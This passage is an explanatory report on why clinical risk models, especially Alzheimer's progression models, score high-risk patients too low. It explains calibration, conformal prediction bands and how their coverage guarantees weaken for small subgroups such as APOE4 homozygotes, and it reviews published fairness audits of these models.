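# Clinical prediction models that score high-risk patients too low, and whether calibrated uncertainty reduces the harm

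## How a risk model scores a patient too low, and what calibrated uncertainty is

A clinical prediction model uses facts about a patient, such as age, test results or a brain scan, to estimate the chance that the patient has or will develop a disease. Doctors use the estimate to decide whom to treat, test further or leave alone. A model can be accurate on average and still give low scores to some of the people most likely to fall ill, who then go without treatment or further tests. Alzheimer's disease is a well-developed example. One proposed remedy is conformal prediction, which puts a margin of error around any model's output that contains the true value at a known rate.

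Tassopoulou, Stamouli and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands*, describe one patient whom a model scored too low. The patient had mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a measurable decline in memory or thinking that falls short of dementia, and later developed Alzheimer's dementia. Researchers call such a patient a progressor. A neural network forecast the volume of the patient's hippocampus, a brain structure that shrinks as Alzheimer's disease advances, and produced its own margin of error for the forecast. Even the fastest shrinkage within that margin was only 0.011 standard deviations a month. This was below the researchers' threshold for high risk, so the patient was classified as stable. The volumes measured by the scanner went outside the margin.

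This patient is a record in a research database, so the low-risk label did not affect their care. In a clinic, the same label can delay treatment or keep the patient out of a drug trial, the two harms that Tassopoulou and colleagues name. When they used conformal prediction to widen the margin, the worst-case shrinkage rose to 0.020 standard deviations a month and the patient moved into the high-risk group. They picked the case to illustrate their method, so it shows how the error happens but not how often.

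### The patients and the data

Everyone carries two copies of the APOE gene, which comes in versions E2, E3 and E4. E4, or APOE4, raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, and two copies raise it more than one. People with one copy of APOE4 are called heterozygotes, and people with two are called homozygotes.

Researchers track cognitive decline with two clinical scores, and *Quantifying generalization error in machine learning prediction of cognitive decline* (Hüppi, Langer and Vieira, 2026) uses both. The Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) tests orientation, attention, memory, language and the ability to copy a figure. It is scored out of 30, and a lower score is worse. For the Clinical Dementia Rating Sum of Boxes (CDR-SB), a clinician rates six areas, including memory, judgement and personal care, from 0 for no impairment to 3 for severe impairment. The total ranges from 0 to 18, and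 a higher total is worse.

Much of the data comes from two American research cohorts. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) began in 2003 to test whether repeated brain scans, other biological markers and clinical tests could together track MCI and early Alzheimer's disease. OASIS-3 pools scans and clinical records from studies at Washington University's Alzheimer's research centre. Hüppi and colleagues kept everyone with at least three clinical visits, which left 1,237 participants from ADNI and 662 from OASIS-3. The two groups were different. At the start, 607 of the ADNI participants had MCI, compared with 12 in OASIS-3, so a model trained on OASIS-3 has data from hardly any patients with MCI. ADNI also had 122 participants with two copies of APOE4, compared with 35 in OASIS-3. The ADNI group declined faster, losing an average of 0.67 MMSE points a year, compared with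 0.32 in OASIS-3.

Tassopoulou and colleagues combined ADNI with the Baltimore Longitudinal Study of Aging, whose participants were cognitively normal when they joined. The combined cohort of 2,200 people included 765 with MCI, 707 with one copy of APOE4 and 161 (7.3%) with two copies.

### Underscoring

Underscoring means giving a patient a risk score lower than the patient's true risk warrants. When the outcome is yes or no, nobody can see the true risk of one person. A patient with a score of 10% who later develops dementia may have had exactly the right score, because one in ten such patients should. Underscoring of a probability only shows up in groups, and *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) gives a formula that measures it:

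δ(z) = E[Y − ŝ | Z = z]

Here Y is 1 for a patient who has the event and 0 for one who does not, ŝ is the predicted risk, and the average runs over the patients in group z. If 30 of 100 patients in a group fall ill and their average score was 18%, δ is 0.12, and the model underscored the group by 12 percentage points. A negative δ means that it scored them too high. (A forecast of a measured quantity is easier to judge. The next scan gives the hippocampal volume, so a forecast can be visibly too mild for one patient.)

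Treatment complicates the comparison between predicted risk and actual outcomes. If doctors treat the patients with high scores and the treatment works, fewer of them fall ill than the model predicted, so a sound model appears to overestimate risk. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* therefore compares the score with the outcome each patient would have had without treatment, which researchers can only estimate. Treatment could also hide underscoring if a group whose scores are too low receives good care anyway.

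Absolute error measures the size of a model's errors but not their direction, so a large absolute error doesn't show that the model scores patients too low. Hüppi and colleagues trained a model on one cohort, tested it on the other, and found that its average absolute error grew with age, severity of impairment and number of APOE4 copies. This doesn't establish that the model misses decline in the people at highest genetic risk, because some of its errors overestimate decline. Among ADNI patients with MCI who improved on the CDR-SB, the model trained on OASIS-3 predicted worsening for 30%. Almost any model will make large errors in both directions for a group whose members decline at very different speeds, and only the signed average error shows whether it predicts too much or too little decline overall.

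### Missed detections and false alarms

To act on a score, a clinic sets a threshold and flags every patient at or above it for treatment or a further test. A missed detection is a patient who has or will develop the condition but is not flagged. A false alarm is a flagged patient who does not have the condition and will not develop it. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged patients who are true cases.

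Take an invented clinic with 1,000 patients, 100 of whom will develop the disease, and one model with two possible thresholds.

| | Flag at 20% risk or above | Flag at 10% risk or above |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 150 | 300 |
| True cases flagged | 60 | 85 |
| Missed detections | 40 | 15 |
| False alarms | 90 | 215 |
| Sensitivity | 60 / 100 = 60% | 85 / 100 = 85% |
| Precision | 60 / 150 = 40% | 85 / 300 = 28% |

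The lower threshold catches 25 more cases but produces 125 more false alarms. Lowering a threshold can only add people to the flagged list, so it can't increase missed cases or reduce false alarms. When a new method catches more patients than an old one, the fair comparison is therefore with the old one at a lower threshold. The new method adds nothing if the old one would have caught the same patients with the same number of false alarms.

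Whether finding 25 extra cases justifies 125 false alarms is a medical question. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, show that the choice of threshold implies an answer. A clinic that acts at 10% risk accepts up to nine false alarms per true case, and one that acts at 5% accepts up to nineteen. The lower threshold in the table produces five false alarms per extra case, well within what a clinic acting at 10% accepts. Van Calster and colleagues also object to choosing the threshold by Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one (specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the model leaves unflagged). The index treats a one-point gain in either measure as equally valuable, which they say is almost never true in medicine. Tassopoulou and colleagues used this index to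 separate stable patients from progressors.

The most common summary of a model's performance, the AUC, does not use a threshold. It is the probability that a random true case gets a higher score than a random non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not show whether all of them are too low. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant and that reached an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women. If every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, the AUC would still be 0.91, but a woman at extremely high risk would fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

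### Calibration of probabilities

The word "calibration" has two meanings in this field. In the older sense, a model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities agree with observed frequencies. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) distinguish four increasingly strict levels of this agreement.

- Mean calibration asks only that the average predicted risk equal the overall event rate.
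- Weak calibration adds that the scores should be neither too extreme nor too timid on the whole. Statisticians check this with a calibration slope, whose target is 1. A slope above 1 means that the scores huddle too close to the average, so that high-risk patients get scores that are too low.
- Moderate calibration asks that of the patients given a 10% risk, 10 in 100 have the event, and likewise at every other score.
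- Strong calibration asks for the same agreement at every combination of patient characteristics. Van Calster and colleagues call this utopian.

A model with moderate but not strong calibration can still score a group of patients too low. In the invented clinic, the 10% threshold leaves 700 patients unflagged, 15 of whom will fall ill. Suppose the model gives all 700 the same score, 2.1%, which is 15 in 700. At that score it is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose that 70 of the 700 carry two copies of a risk gene and that 8 of the 15 cases are among them. The carriers' true risk is 8 in 70, or 11.4%, so the model has scored them more than nine points too low. The other 630 patients have 7 cases, a risk of 1.1%, so the model has scored them about one point too high. The two errors cancel exactly across the 700 patients. With correct scores, all 70 carriers would have passed the 10% threshold,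 and the clinic would have found 8 more cases with 62 more false alarms. That is fewer than eight false alarms per case, which is acceptable under a 10% threshold.

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) notes that errors in patients with a particular medical history barely change the overall calibration figure when those patients are few. It also notes that a model which gives everyone the population average is perfectly calibrated, though it cannot distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) gives a small example in which a moderately calibrated model does more good than harm overall, but the men would have been better off if the clinic had treated no one.

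This also happens with a score similar to one used in practice. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined public synthetic data modelled on an American algorithm that picks patients for extra care. The original algorithm understated Black patients' needs because it predicted costs, and Black patients incurred lower costs than equally ill white patients. The researchers converted its score into a prediction of chronic illness and sorted the records into groups of similar patients. They detected no overall error, but the score was too low for the sickest third of patient-years and too high for the rest.

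A clinic that finds such a pattern can recalibrate the model by adjusting its scores to match the observed frequencies. Conformal prediction instead leaves each score unchanged and adds a margin.

### Calibration of bands: split conformal prediction

In its second meaning, calibration concerns a range around a prediction, or a set of possible diagnoses. Coverage is the share of patients whose true outcome lies inside the range or set, and a well-calibrated method delivers the coverage it promises, say 90%. Conformal prediction achieves this for any model whatever. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the standard version, split conformal prediction, in four steps:

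1. Train the model on one part of the data.
2. Apply it to n patients whom it has not seen and whose outcomes are known, and record the absolute error for each. These patients form the calibration set.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean "round up", and α is the share of misses the user will tolerate. Call this error q.
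4. For each new patient, report the model's prediction plus or minus q.

Suppose a model predicts the percentage of hippocampal volume a patient will lose over two years, and 19 patients are available for calibration. The model's errors for these patients, invented for this example and sorted, are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.3, 2.5, 2.8, 3.1, 3.5, 4.2 and 6.0 percentage points. For 90% coverage, α is 0.1, so k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 18th smallest error is 4.2, so a new patient with a predicted loss of 3% gets a band from a gain of 1.2% to a loss of 7.2%.

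This gives 90% coverage because, if nothing sets the new patient apart from the 19 calibration patients, the new patient's unknown error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the errors are ranked by size. The band contains the truth whenever the new error is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration error, which happens for 18 of the 20 places, or 90%. This holds even if the model is bad. A bad model makes larger errors, so q is larger and the bands are too wide to be useful, but they still have 90% coverage.

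The argument requires exchangeability, the assumption that swapping calibration patients with new patients wouldn't change the statistics. Patients drawn at random from one population satisfy it, but those at a hospital with different scanners or a different mix of patients may not, and Tassopoulou and colleagues warn that their guarantee may fail there. A model calibrated on OASIS-3, which has 12 MCI patients, would have no such guarantee in a memory clinic.

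The size of the calibration set matters too. With fewer than nine patients, k exceeds n at 90% coverage, so no error of that rank exists and the method returns an infinitely wide band. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) includes this case in its definition. Nineteen patients are enough for a finite band, but the 90% is then an average over all the sets of 19 the clinic might have drawn. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) reproduces a formula for how much coverage varies between sets. By that formula, the actual coverage is between about 77% and 98% for nine in ten sets of 19. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend around 1,000 calibration patients, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%.

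In this simple form, every patient gets a band of the same width. Tassopoulou and colleagues instead divide each error by the model's estimate of its uncertainty, so q becomes a multiplier on that estimate and patients who are harder to predict get wider bands. Because their patients have several scans at irregular times, they keep only the worst scaled error across all of each calibration patient's visits. The resulting band covers a new patient's whole trajectory with the chosen probability. They judge risk from the pessimistic edge of the band, which is the fastest plausible shrinkage. A wider band therefore moved the patient at the start of this section across the high-risk threshold, even if the central forecast stayed the same. Widening every patient's band would make every patient's worst case steeper, so it is important to compare this method with lowering the threshold.

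For a yes-or-no outcome, the same recipe produces a set of labels instead of a band. The error for each calibration patient is one minus the predicted probability of the outcome that occurred. If q is 0.7, the set for a new patient contains every label with a predicted probability of at least 0.3. A patient with a predicted 45% chance of progressing gets both labels, "stable" and "progressor", while one with a 12% chance gets only "stable".

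### Calibrating by group, and declining to decide

A band calibrated on all patients together, or population-level band, has only marginal coverage, meaning that its 90% is an average over everyone. In the 2,200-person cohort, such a band could miss every APOE4 homozygote and still achieve 90% coverage overall, since they are only 7.3% of the total. Some medical writers nonetheless describe conformal prediction as a personal measure of uncertainty. Jessica lists this misreading first of four in a statistics blog post, *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*.

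Group-conditional calibration, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, is the usual fix. The user names the groups in advance, sorts the calibration patients into them and runs the procedure separately for each, so that a homozygote's band depends only on the errors of other homozygotes. Vazquez and Facelli (2022), in *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences*, trace its use in this field to early work that predicted progression from MCI to dementia with ADNI data. The drawback is that each group has fewer calibration patients. Tassopoulou and colleagues set aside about 396 people for calibration, of whom about 29 would be homozygotes. For 29 people k is 27, so the third-largest error among them sets the width of the band for the whole group.

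Abstention means that the model makes no decision and refers the case to a clinician or a further test. A simple rule based on label sets is to act when the set holds one label and refer when it holds both. Under that rule, the patient with the 45% score goes to a specialist, who can order another scan or repeat the memory tests. But the rule depends only on the score. If the patient with the 12% score also has a true risk of 45%, their set still contains only "stable", and they are not referred.

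## Audits of stored records: which patients the models get wrong

Researchers check whether a model scores high-risk patients too low by running it on stored records of people whose outcomes are known and comparing its errors between groups. Most of these audits report how large the errors were or what share of cases the model missed, but only some report whether the scores were too low.

### Alzheimer's disease and cognitive decline

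Hüppi and colleagues used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Each forest used 83 variables per person, including memory tests, APOE genotype and the volumes of brain regions, to predict how fast the person's MMSE and CDR-SB scores would change. When trained and tested in the same cohort, the forests explained 41% or 42% of the variation in CDR-SB change. A forest trained on OASIS-3 explained 35% of the variation in ADNI, and one trained on ADNI explained 31% in OASIS-3.

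Absolute error rose with age, impairment and the number of APOE4 copies partly because healthy people are easy to predict. In OASIS-3, 55% of participants started with a CDR-SB of zero and stayed there, and nearly all of them were cognitively normal. A forest that predicts no change for such people is almost always right.

The audit also tested how much the forests relied on APOE. Accuracy hardly fell when the researchers shuffled the APOE data among participants. Perhaps the memory tests and brain volumes already provide the information the gene would add. Or perhaps people with two copies are so few that errors about them barely affect overall accuracy, in which case the forests may well be scoring them too low. The signed average error for ADNI's 122 homozygotes would help distinguish between these explanations.

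Where the audit's results include the direction of error, they show overscoring. The forest model that wrongly predicted worsening for many improving MCI patients was trained on only 12 people with MCI, and Hüppi and colleagues call its error a systematic bias towards predicting too much decline. Men were also 2.6 to 5.6 percentage points more likely than women to have a real improvement mistaken for worsening.

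An earlier audit of 1,730 ADNI participants does find underscoring. In 2023 Yuan, Linn and Hubbard, in *Algorithmic Fairness of Machine Learning Models for Alzheimer Disease Progression*, tested three models that predicted whether a cognitively normal person would develop MCI and whether a person with MCI would develop Alzheimer's dementia. They compared the average predicted chance in each group with the share who actually progressed, which is the comparison that δ makes. All three models predicted too few progressions from MCI to dementia. For cognitively normal men, the predicted chance of developing MCI was 10 to 14 points too low, against 2 to 5 points for women. For Black participants with MCI, the predicted chance of dementia was 11 to 13 points too low, the largest shortfall of any racial group. (The article then describes these patients as wrongly predicted to progress, which is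 the opposite of what its own figures show.)

In the same audit, the models' sensitivity for progression from MCI to dementia was 24 to 48 points lower for Hispanic participants than for others. These gaps are very uncertain because only 10 Hispanic, 7 Black and 6 Asian participants progressed, compared with 298 white participants. The researchers spread the data over ten test sets, so each set had about one Hispanic participant who progressed, whom the model either caught or missed. For logistic regression, the sensitivity gap between Black and white participants was 14.5 points, with a standard deviation of 51.6. Yuan and colleagues ran no significance tests, partly because groups this small would have made them nearly useless. They also found more false alarms among Hispanic participants. Uniformly low scores would have produced fewer false alarms, so if the result is real, the models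 were worse at distinguishing Hispanic patients who would progress from those who would not.

A newer model, also tested on ADNI, has much smaller gaps. According to *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026), it missed 18.6% of the men who progressed and 15.8% of the women, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The largest gap among seven groups was 9.2 percentage points, but several racial groups had fewer than 30 people.

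Other dementia audits use measures that don't distinguish missed cases from false alarms. Liu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*, predicted dementia a year ahead from the medical records of two groups of Minnesota residents. Their models generally had a higher balanced error rate for people of lower socioeconomic status. This rate is the average of the share of cases missed and the share of healthy people falsely flagged. A model that misses 40% of cases and falsely flags 10% of healthy people has a rate of 25%, and so does a model that misses 10% and falsely flags 40%. The larger error among poorer patients might therefore consist mainly of false alarms.

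### Chest X-rays and health needs

In the best-known audit of missed diagnoses, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported in 2021 that models wrongly labelled chest X-rays as free of disease more often when the patients were female, young, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid, the American programme for people on low incomes. Researchers call these missed detections underdiagnosis, and a score that is too low is only one possible reason for them.

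Newer models trained differently have the same problem. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, audited CheXzero, which learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' written reports instead of disease labels. On 666 X-rays, it matched or beat three radiologists overall, with AUCs of about 0.92 to 0.94 for three findings. But the gaps between groups in the share of cases missed were larger for the model than for the radiologists. In a bigger dataset from Boston, the model was more likely to call women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40 healthy when they were ill, and the rate was higher still for Black women. Groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. This pattern is expected when a group's scores sit lower on the scale, and Yang and colleagues set the threshold by Youden's index.

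Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested how general this pattern is. They used nine public image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier on each encoder for each of 13 findings. Each of the 117 models had a single threshold, set to catch 80% of cases in a validation sample. Two American hospitals had recorded patients' race. No model's AUC differed statistically significantly by race within either hospital, but false-alarm rates did in 107 models at the first hospital and 54 at the second. The typical gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

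Groups with fewer false alarms usually had more missed findings. Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the models typically caught 50% of findings in Hispanic patients, with a false-alarm rate of 13%, and 70% in white patients, with a false-alarm rate of 28%. The evidence on missed findings is weaker than that on false alarms, because no racial difference in sensitivity was statistically significant within either hospital. The results also don't prove that the models rank patients equally well in every group, because at the first hospital the test would typically not have detected an AUC difference smaller than about 0.08.

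Lotfinia and colleagues also show how easily an audit can mistake chance for bias. They shuffled the race labels among patients, so that any remaining difference was accidental, and tested for differences in false-alarm rates. A test that treated every X-ray as independent gave a significant result 52% of the time, compared with the expected 5% when they kept each patient's X-rays together. Combining hospitals can also mislead. With all patients pooled, 40 of the 117 models had a significant racial difference in AUC, probably because the hospitals treated different mixes of patients. Still, of 21 group differences in published chest X-ray studies, 16 remained significant after an adjustment for repeated images.

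In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, researchers gave three general-purpose language models that read images (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) 286 radiology cases, each in eight versions that differed only in the patient's stated race and sex. In ten results, one racial group had significantly lower accuracy, and in four of those the group was Black patients. With four groups, an even split would give two or three, so this is weak evidence that the models are least accurate for Black patients. When the researchers prompted the models to reason step by step, no significant differences remained. These results don't show whether the models underscored patients' risk, because a wrong diagnosis can be too severe or too mild.

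The clearest case outside dementia of a model scoring patients too low is the American algorithm that picked patients for extra care by predicting their costs. Obermeyer and colleagues audited it in 2019 and found that Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score, so the algorithm was scoring Black patients too low for how sick they were. *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction* (Afrose, Song and colleagues, 2022) repeats the figure. The auditors could see the problem only because they compared scores with illness. Comparing scores with costs, which the algorithm was built to predict, might not have revealed it.

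These audits point to four causes of missed patients, and uncertainty methods can help with some of them.

### Few training cases

A model trained on few patients of some kind will estimate their risk imprecisely. If 40% of people with MCI progress, a sample of 12 will include three or fewer progressors about 23% of the time, giving an estimated risk of 25% or less. About 16% of the time it will include seven or more, giving an estimate of at least 58%. In a sample of 607, the estimate will usually fall between 36% and 44%. Having few patients therefore makes errors larger in both directions, but doesn't by itself make scores too low.

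A group's share of the data also explains less than it seems to. In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues examined a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. Its AUC was 0.86 for Black patients, who made up 9% of the data, but 0.91 for Asian patients (2%) and 0.97 for Hispanic patients (3%). *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection* describes a classifier trained on brain scans from 432 people, balanced by age and sex. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was still 88% for women and 79% for men. Lotfinia and colleagues trained some of their own encoders on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group, but the gap in false alarms stayed about the same.

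Cases can also be scarce because the outcome is rare. Afrose and colleagues tested a neural network on intensive-care records in which 13.5% of patients died. Its overall accuracy was 85%, and it correctly identified 88% of the survivors but only 61% of the deaths. They then added copies of the deaths from one underrepresented group at a time to the training data, which raised sensitivity for such groups by up to 38%. A lower threshold might have achieved some of that gain, since extra copies of deaths push a group's scores up. Liu and colleagues similarly added synthetic records of poorer patients. This tended to narrow the gap on the measure of poverty they had used for balancing, but sometimes widened it on another.

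An uncertainty method can help by measuring how wrong the model tends to be about such patients and widening the margin to match, whereas the forests of Hüppi and colleagues give a single number per patient with no margin. But an uncertainty method needs calibration patients of the same kind. If a researcher set aside all 12 MCI patients in OASIS-3 for a separate 90% band, the largest of their errors would set the width for everyone with MCI, and the model would have none left to learn from. Myers, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models*, instead compute an "unreliability score" for each prediction, which doesn't require named groups. Among more than 40,000 patients with acute heart disease, the risk model was less accurate for those with high scores.

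### Predictions pulled towards the average

Many models predict by averaging over similar patients, which pulls predictions for extreme cases toward the middle. Suppose a decision tree groups five training patients together. One has two copies of APOE4 and lost 4 MMSE points a year, and the other four lost 0.5 points each. The tree predicts a loss of 1.2 points a year for any new patient who resembles them. If a new patient with two copies also loses 4 points, the prediction is less than a third of the actual loss. For a new patient who loses 0.5 points, it is more than twice the actual loss.

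This may explain some of the overscoring in MCI. If the forest that explained 35% of the variation in ADNI was well calibrated, its predictions varied only about 59% as much as the real outcomes (the square root of 0.35). Patients who improve will then tend to get forecasts that are too gloomy, and those who decline fastest will get forecasts that are too mild. Some of this error is unavoidable because nobody can fully predict a patient's course, so an audit that groups patients by how they turned out will find such errors in any model. Only groups that a doctor could identify beforehand, such as APOE4 homozygotes, can show whether the model could have predicted better.

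*Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* reports calibration slopes above 1 for every group, from 1.14 for Black participants to 1.31 for women, which suggests the same pull toward the middle. If a score of 50% is accurate, a slope of 1.31 means that women with a score of 70% have a true risk of about 75%, and women with a score of 20% have a true risk of about 14%. The small gaps in sensitivity between groups don't reveal this, because the scores are too close to the middle in every group.

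Recalibration is the direct remedy, and researchers have tried it group by group on cardiovascular risk calculators. A conformal band can be wide enough to include the true value, but how patients are grouped determines whether it does so for those who need it. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) reports that population-level bands often fall short of their stated coverage in high-risk Alzheimer's groups.

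### A label that mismeasures illness

A model learns to predict whatever is labeled as the outcome in its training data. For example, two patients might have the same four chronic conditions, but one sees specialists regularly and costs $10,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $6,000. A model that predicts cost perfectly will rank the second patient lower, although both are equally ill.

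In dementia, the faulty label is often a missing diagnosis. Tran, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer’s disease*, studied the health records of about 97,000 patients at the University of California, Los Angeles. In every group, far fewer patients had a recorded diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease than expected from population studies. An ordinary model treats undiagnosed patients as healthy. Tran and colleagues treated them as unknown, labelled the most likely cases as ill until the proportion of ill patients in each group was close to the population estimate, and retrained the model.

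| Group | Recorded Alzheimer's | Population estimate | Sensitivity, ordinary model | Sensitivity, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4.3% | 10% | 45% | 80% |
| Black | 5.8% | 18.6% | 51% | 81% |
| Hispanic | 4.3% | 14% | 52% | 77% |
| East Asian | 3.9% | 7.4% | 39% | 77% |

The ordinary model's scores were too low for almost everyone except those it placed at the bottom of the scale. A different threshold, which flagged more patients, raised its sensitivity to between 57% and 62%, still well below the corrected model's. One weakness of the comparison is that nobody examined the undiagnosed patients. Tran and colleagues instead counted them as true cases if they had related diagnostic codes or medications, and some of those codes were also among the model's most influential inputs. Genetic data from a separate sample provide a partial check. Among undiagnosed white, Black and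 East Asian patients, those the corrected model flagged had more copies of APOE4 on average than those it didn't flag. Among undiagnosed Hispanic patients, those it flagged had slightly fewer copies than those it didn't.

Roller and colleagues also found faulty labels in ambulance records from a German emergency department, where about 30% of the urgency labels were wrong. For chest X-rays, *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) argues that labels are probably not a major cause of the gaps, because radiologists disagreed with one another about equally often in every group. That argument covers only random mistakes, because radiologists who all tend to overlook the same sign of disease in the same patients won't disagree.

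No uncertainty method can correct a wrong label, because these methods are calibrated against the recorded labels. If an undiagnosed patient in the calibration set gets a score of 2%, the method compares that score with the recorded outcome, "healthy", and counts an error of 0.02, which makes similar low scores look reliable. Likewise, a 90% band around predicted costs will contain the patient's cost 90% of the time, however ill the patient is. Recalibration has the same flaw because it uses the same records. Only better labels help, whether they come from examining patients or from outside estimates like those Tran and colleagues used.

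### One threshold for groups with different scores

A model can miss more cases in one group than in another even when all its scores are correct. In an invented example with two groups of 100 patients, a model gives each patient a correct score of either 30% or 10%, and a clinic flags patients who score 20% or above.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 30% score | 50, of whom 15 fall ill | 20, of whom 6 fall ill |
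| Patients with a 10% score | 50, of whom 5 fall ill | 80, of whom 8 fall ill |
| Sensitivity | 15 / 20 = 75% | 6 / 14 = 43% |
| Healthy patients falsely flagged | 35 / 80 = 44% | 14 / 86 = 16% |

The clinic misses more than half the cases in group B and a quarter in group A, even though the model doesn't score either group too low. The AUCs are close, at 0.66 and 0.63. Group B has fewer patients at high risk, so a larger share of its cases comes from the many people at low risk. Disease rates also differ between groups in real data. In the X-rays used in *From Detection to Mitigation*, 18.3% of Black patients had an enlarged heart, compared with 11.5% of white patients.

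Lotfinia and colleagues found the same combination of similar AUCs, fewer false alarms and more missed findings. But a model that wrongly lowered every score in group B could also produce this pattern. Error rates at a threshold can't separate the two explanations, so an auditor also has to compare each group's average score with its observed frequency of disease. If the scores are too low, the model needs recalibrating. If they are right, the clinic has to decide whether catching more cases in group B is worth the extra false alarms. In this example, a lower threshold would mean flagging everyone.

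That choice doesn't require an uncertainty method, although using one can make the choice indirectly. Group-conditional calibration of label sets gives each group its own q, and therefore its own cut-off for including the label "ill", so it is fair to compare it with a model that uses a separate threshold for each group. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the thresholds before retraining a model, but they did not test whether changing them removes the gaps.

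### What stored records leave out

None of these audits measured harm. A missed case might delay a patient's treatment by a year, or have no effect if the doctor has already ordered a scan. The audit of the health-needs algorithm comes closer to measuring harm, because hospitals used the algorithm's scores to offer extra care. Even so, it counted patients' chronic conditions, which shows who was sicker but not how much the extra care would have helped.

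Stored records also can't show whether a clinician would have caught the error. Yang and colleagues had radiologists read the same X-rays as the model, but separately. The gaps between patient groups were smaller for the radiologists than for the model, which suggests that they might correct some of its mistakes. But they might also trust a confident "no finding" and look less carefully. Roller and colleagues point out that intensive-care records don't fully capture what doctors judge at the bedside, so the data also lack some of the information a clinician would use to overrule the model.

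For products already on the market, outsiders often can't do even this kind of audit. HMP Global Learning Network's *Limited Demographic Data Transparency Found in Evidence Supporting FDA-Authorized AI Devices* describes a research letter in JAMA on FDA-authorised AI devices for Alzheimer's disease and related dementias. The public evidence contained too little demographic information for the researchers to judge whether the patients whose data were used for the devices were representative.

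## Mathematical results: what a coverage guarantee promises a subgroup

A conformal band helps patients whom a model scores too low only if it is wide enough for those patients. In symbols, the standard guarantee is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where X is what the clinic knows about a new patient, Y is the patient's outcome, C(X) is the band or label set, and α is the tolerated share of misses. The probability averages over the new patient and over the calibration patients the clinic might have drawn, so coverage can be lower for a particular group, or for the one calibrated model that a hospital uses.

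### How many misses can fall in one group

As the example of APOE4 homozygotes showed, a population-level band can miss a small group entirely. A larger group has some protection, and *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof of a version of this result.

Let p be the group's share of all patients. The group's misses are part of the total, so

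α ≥ P(miss) ≥ P(miss and in the group) = p × P(miss | in the group).

Dividing by p gives a group miss rate of at most α/p. The table applies this bound to a 90% band and the 2,200-person cohort of Tassopoulou and colleagues.

| Group | Share of cohort | Highest possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| APOE4 carriers (one or two copies) | 39.5% | 25% |
| Patients with MCI | 34.8% | 29% |
| One copy of APOE4 | 32.1% | 31% |
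| Black participants | 8.6% | no limit |
| Two copies of APOE4 | 7.3% | no limit |
| Asian participants | 3.9% | no limit |

A 90% band may miss 220 of the 2,200 people. If all 220 are among the 868 carriers, a quarter of the carriers have outcomes outside their bands. For homozygotes, α/p is 137%, so the guarantee doesn't limit how many of them the bands can miss. The same is true of any group that makes up less than a tenth of the population. These are worst cases, and the shortfalls measured in Alzheimer's cohorts are much smaller.

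### Groups with few calibration patients

Calibrating a group separately gives it its own coverage guarantee, but only if the group has enough calibration patients. With n patients and target coverage 1 − α, the kth smallest calibration error sets the band's width, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Since there are only n errors, k cannot exceed n, so the group needs at least ⌈1/α⌉ − 1 patients. That is 9 for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. Tassopoulou and colleagues' calibration set of about 396 would include about 16 Asian participants, enough for a 90% band but not a 95% one. If race and APOE4 status were unrelated, it would include about one Asian APOE4 homozygote.

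If a group is smaller than the minimum size, its band is infinitely wide, so a clinic that judged risk by the worst-case end of the band would have to flag everyone in the group.

*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* uses the largest error in the group instead. The band then fails only if the new patient's error is larger than all n calibration errors, so coverage is n/(n + 1). That is 83% with five calibration patients, 75% with three and 50% with one. The danger is that a doctor can't tell from the band's width that its coverage is below 90%.

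### Groups with more extreme errors

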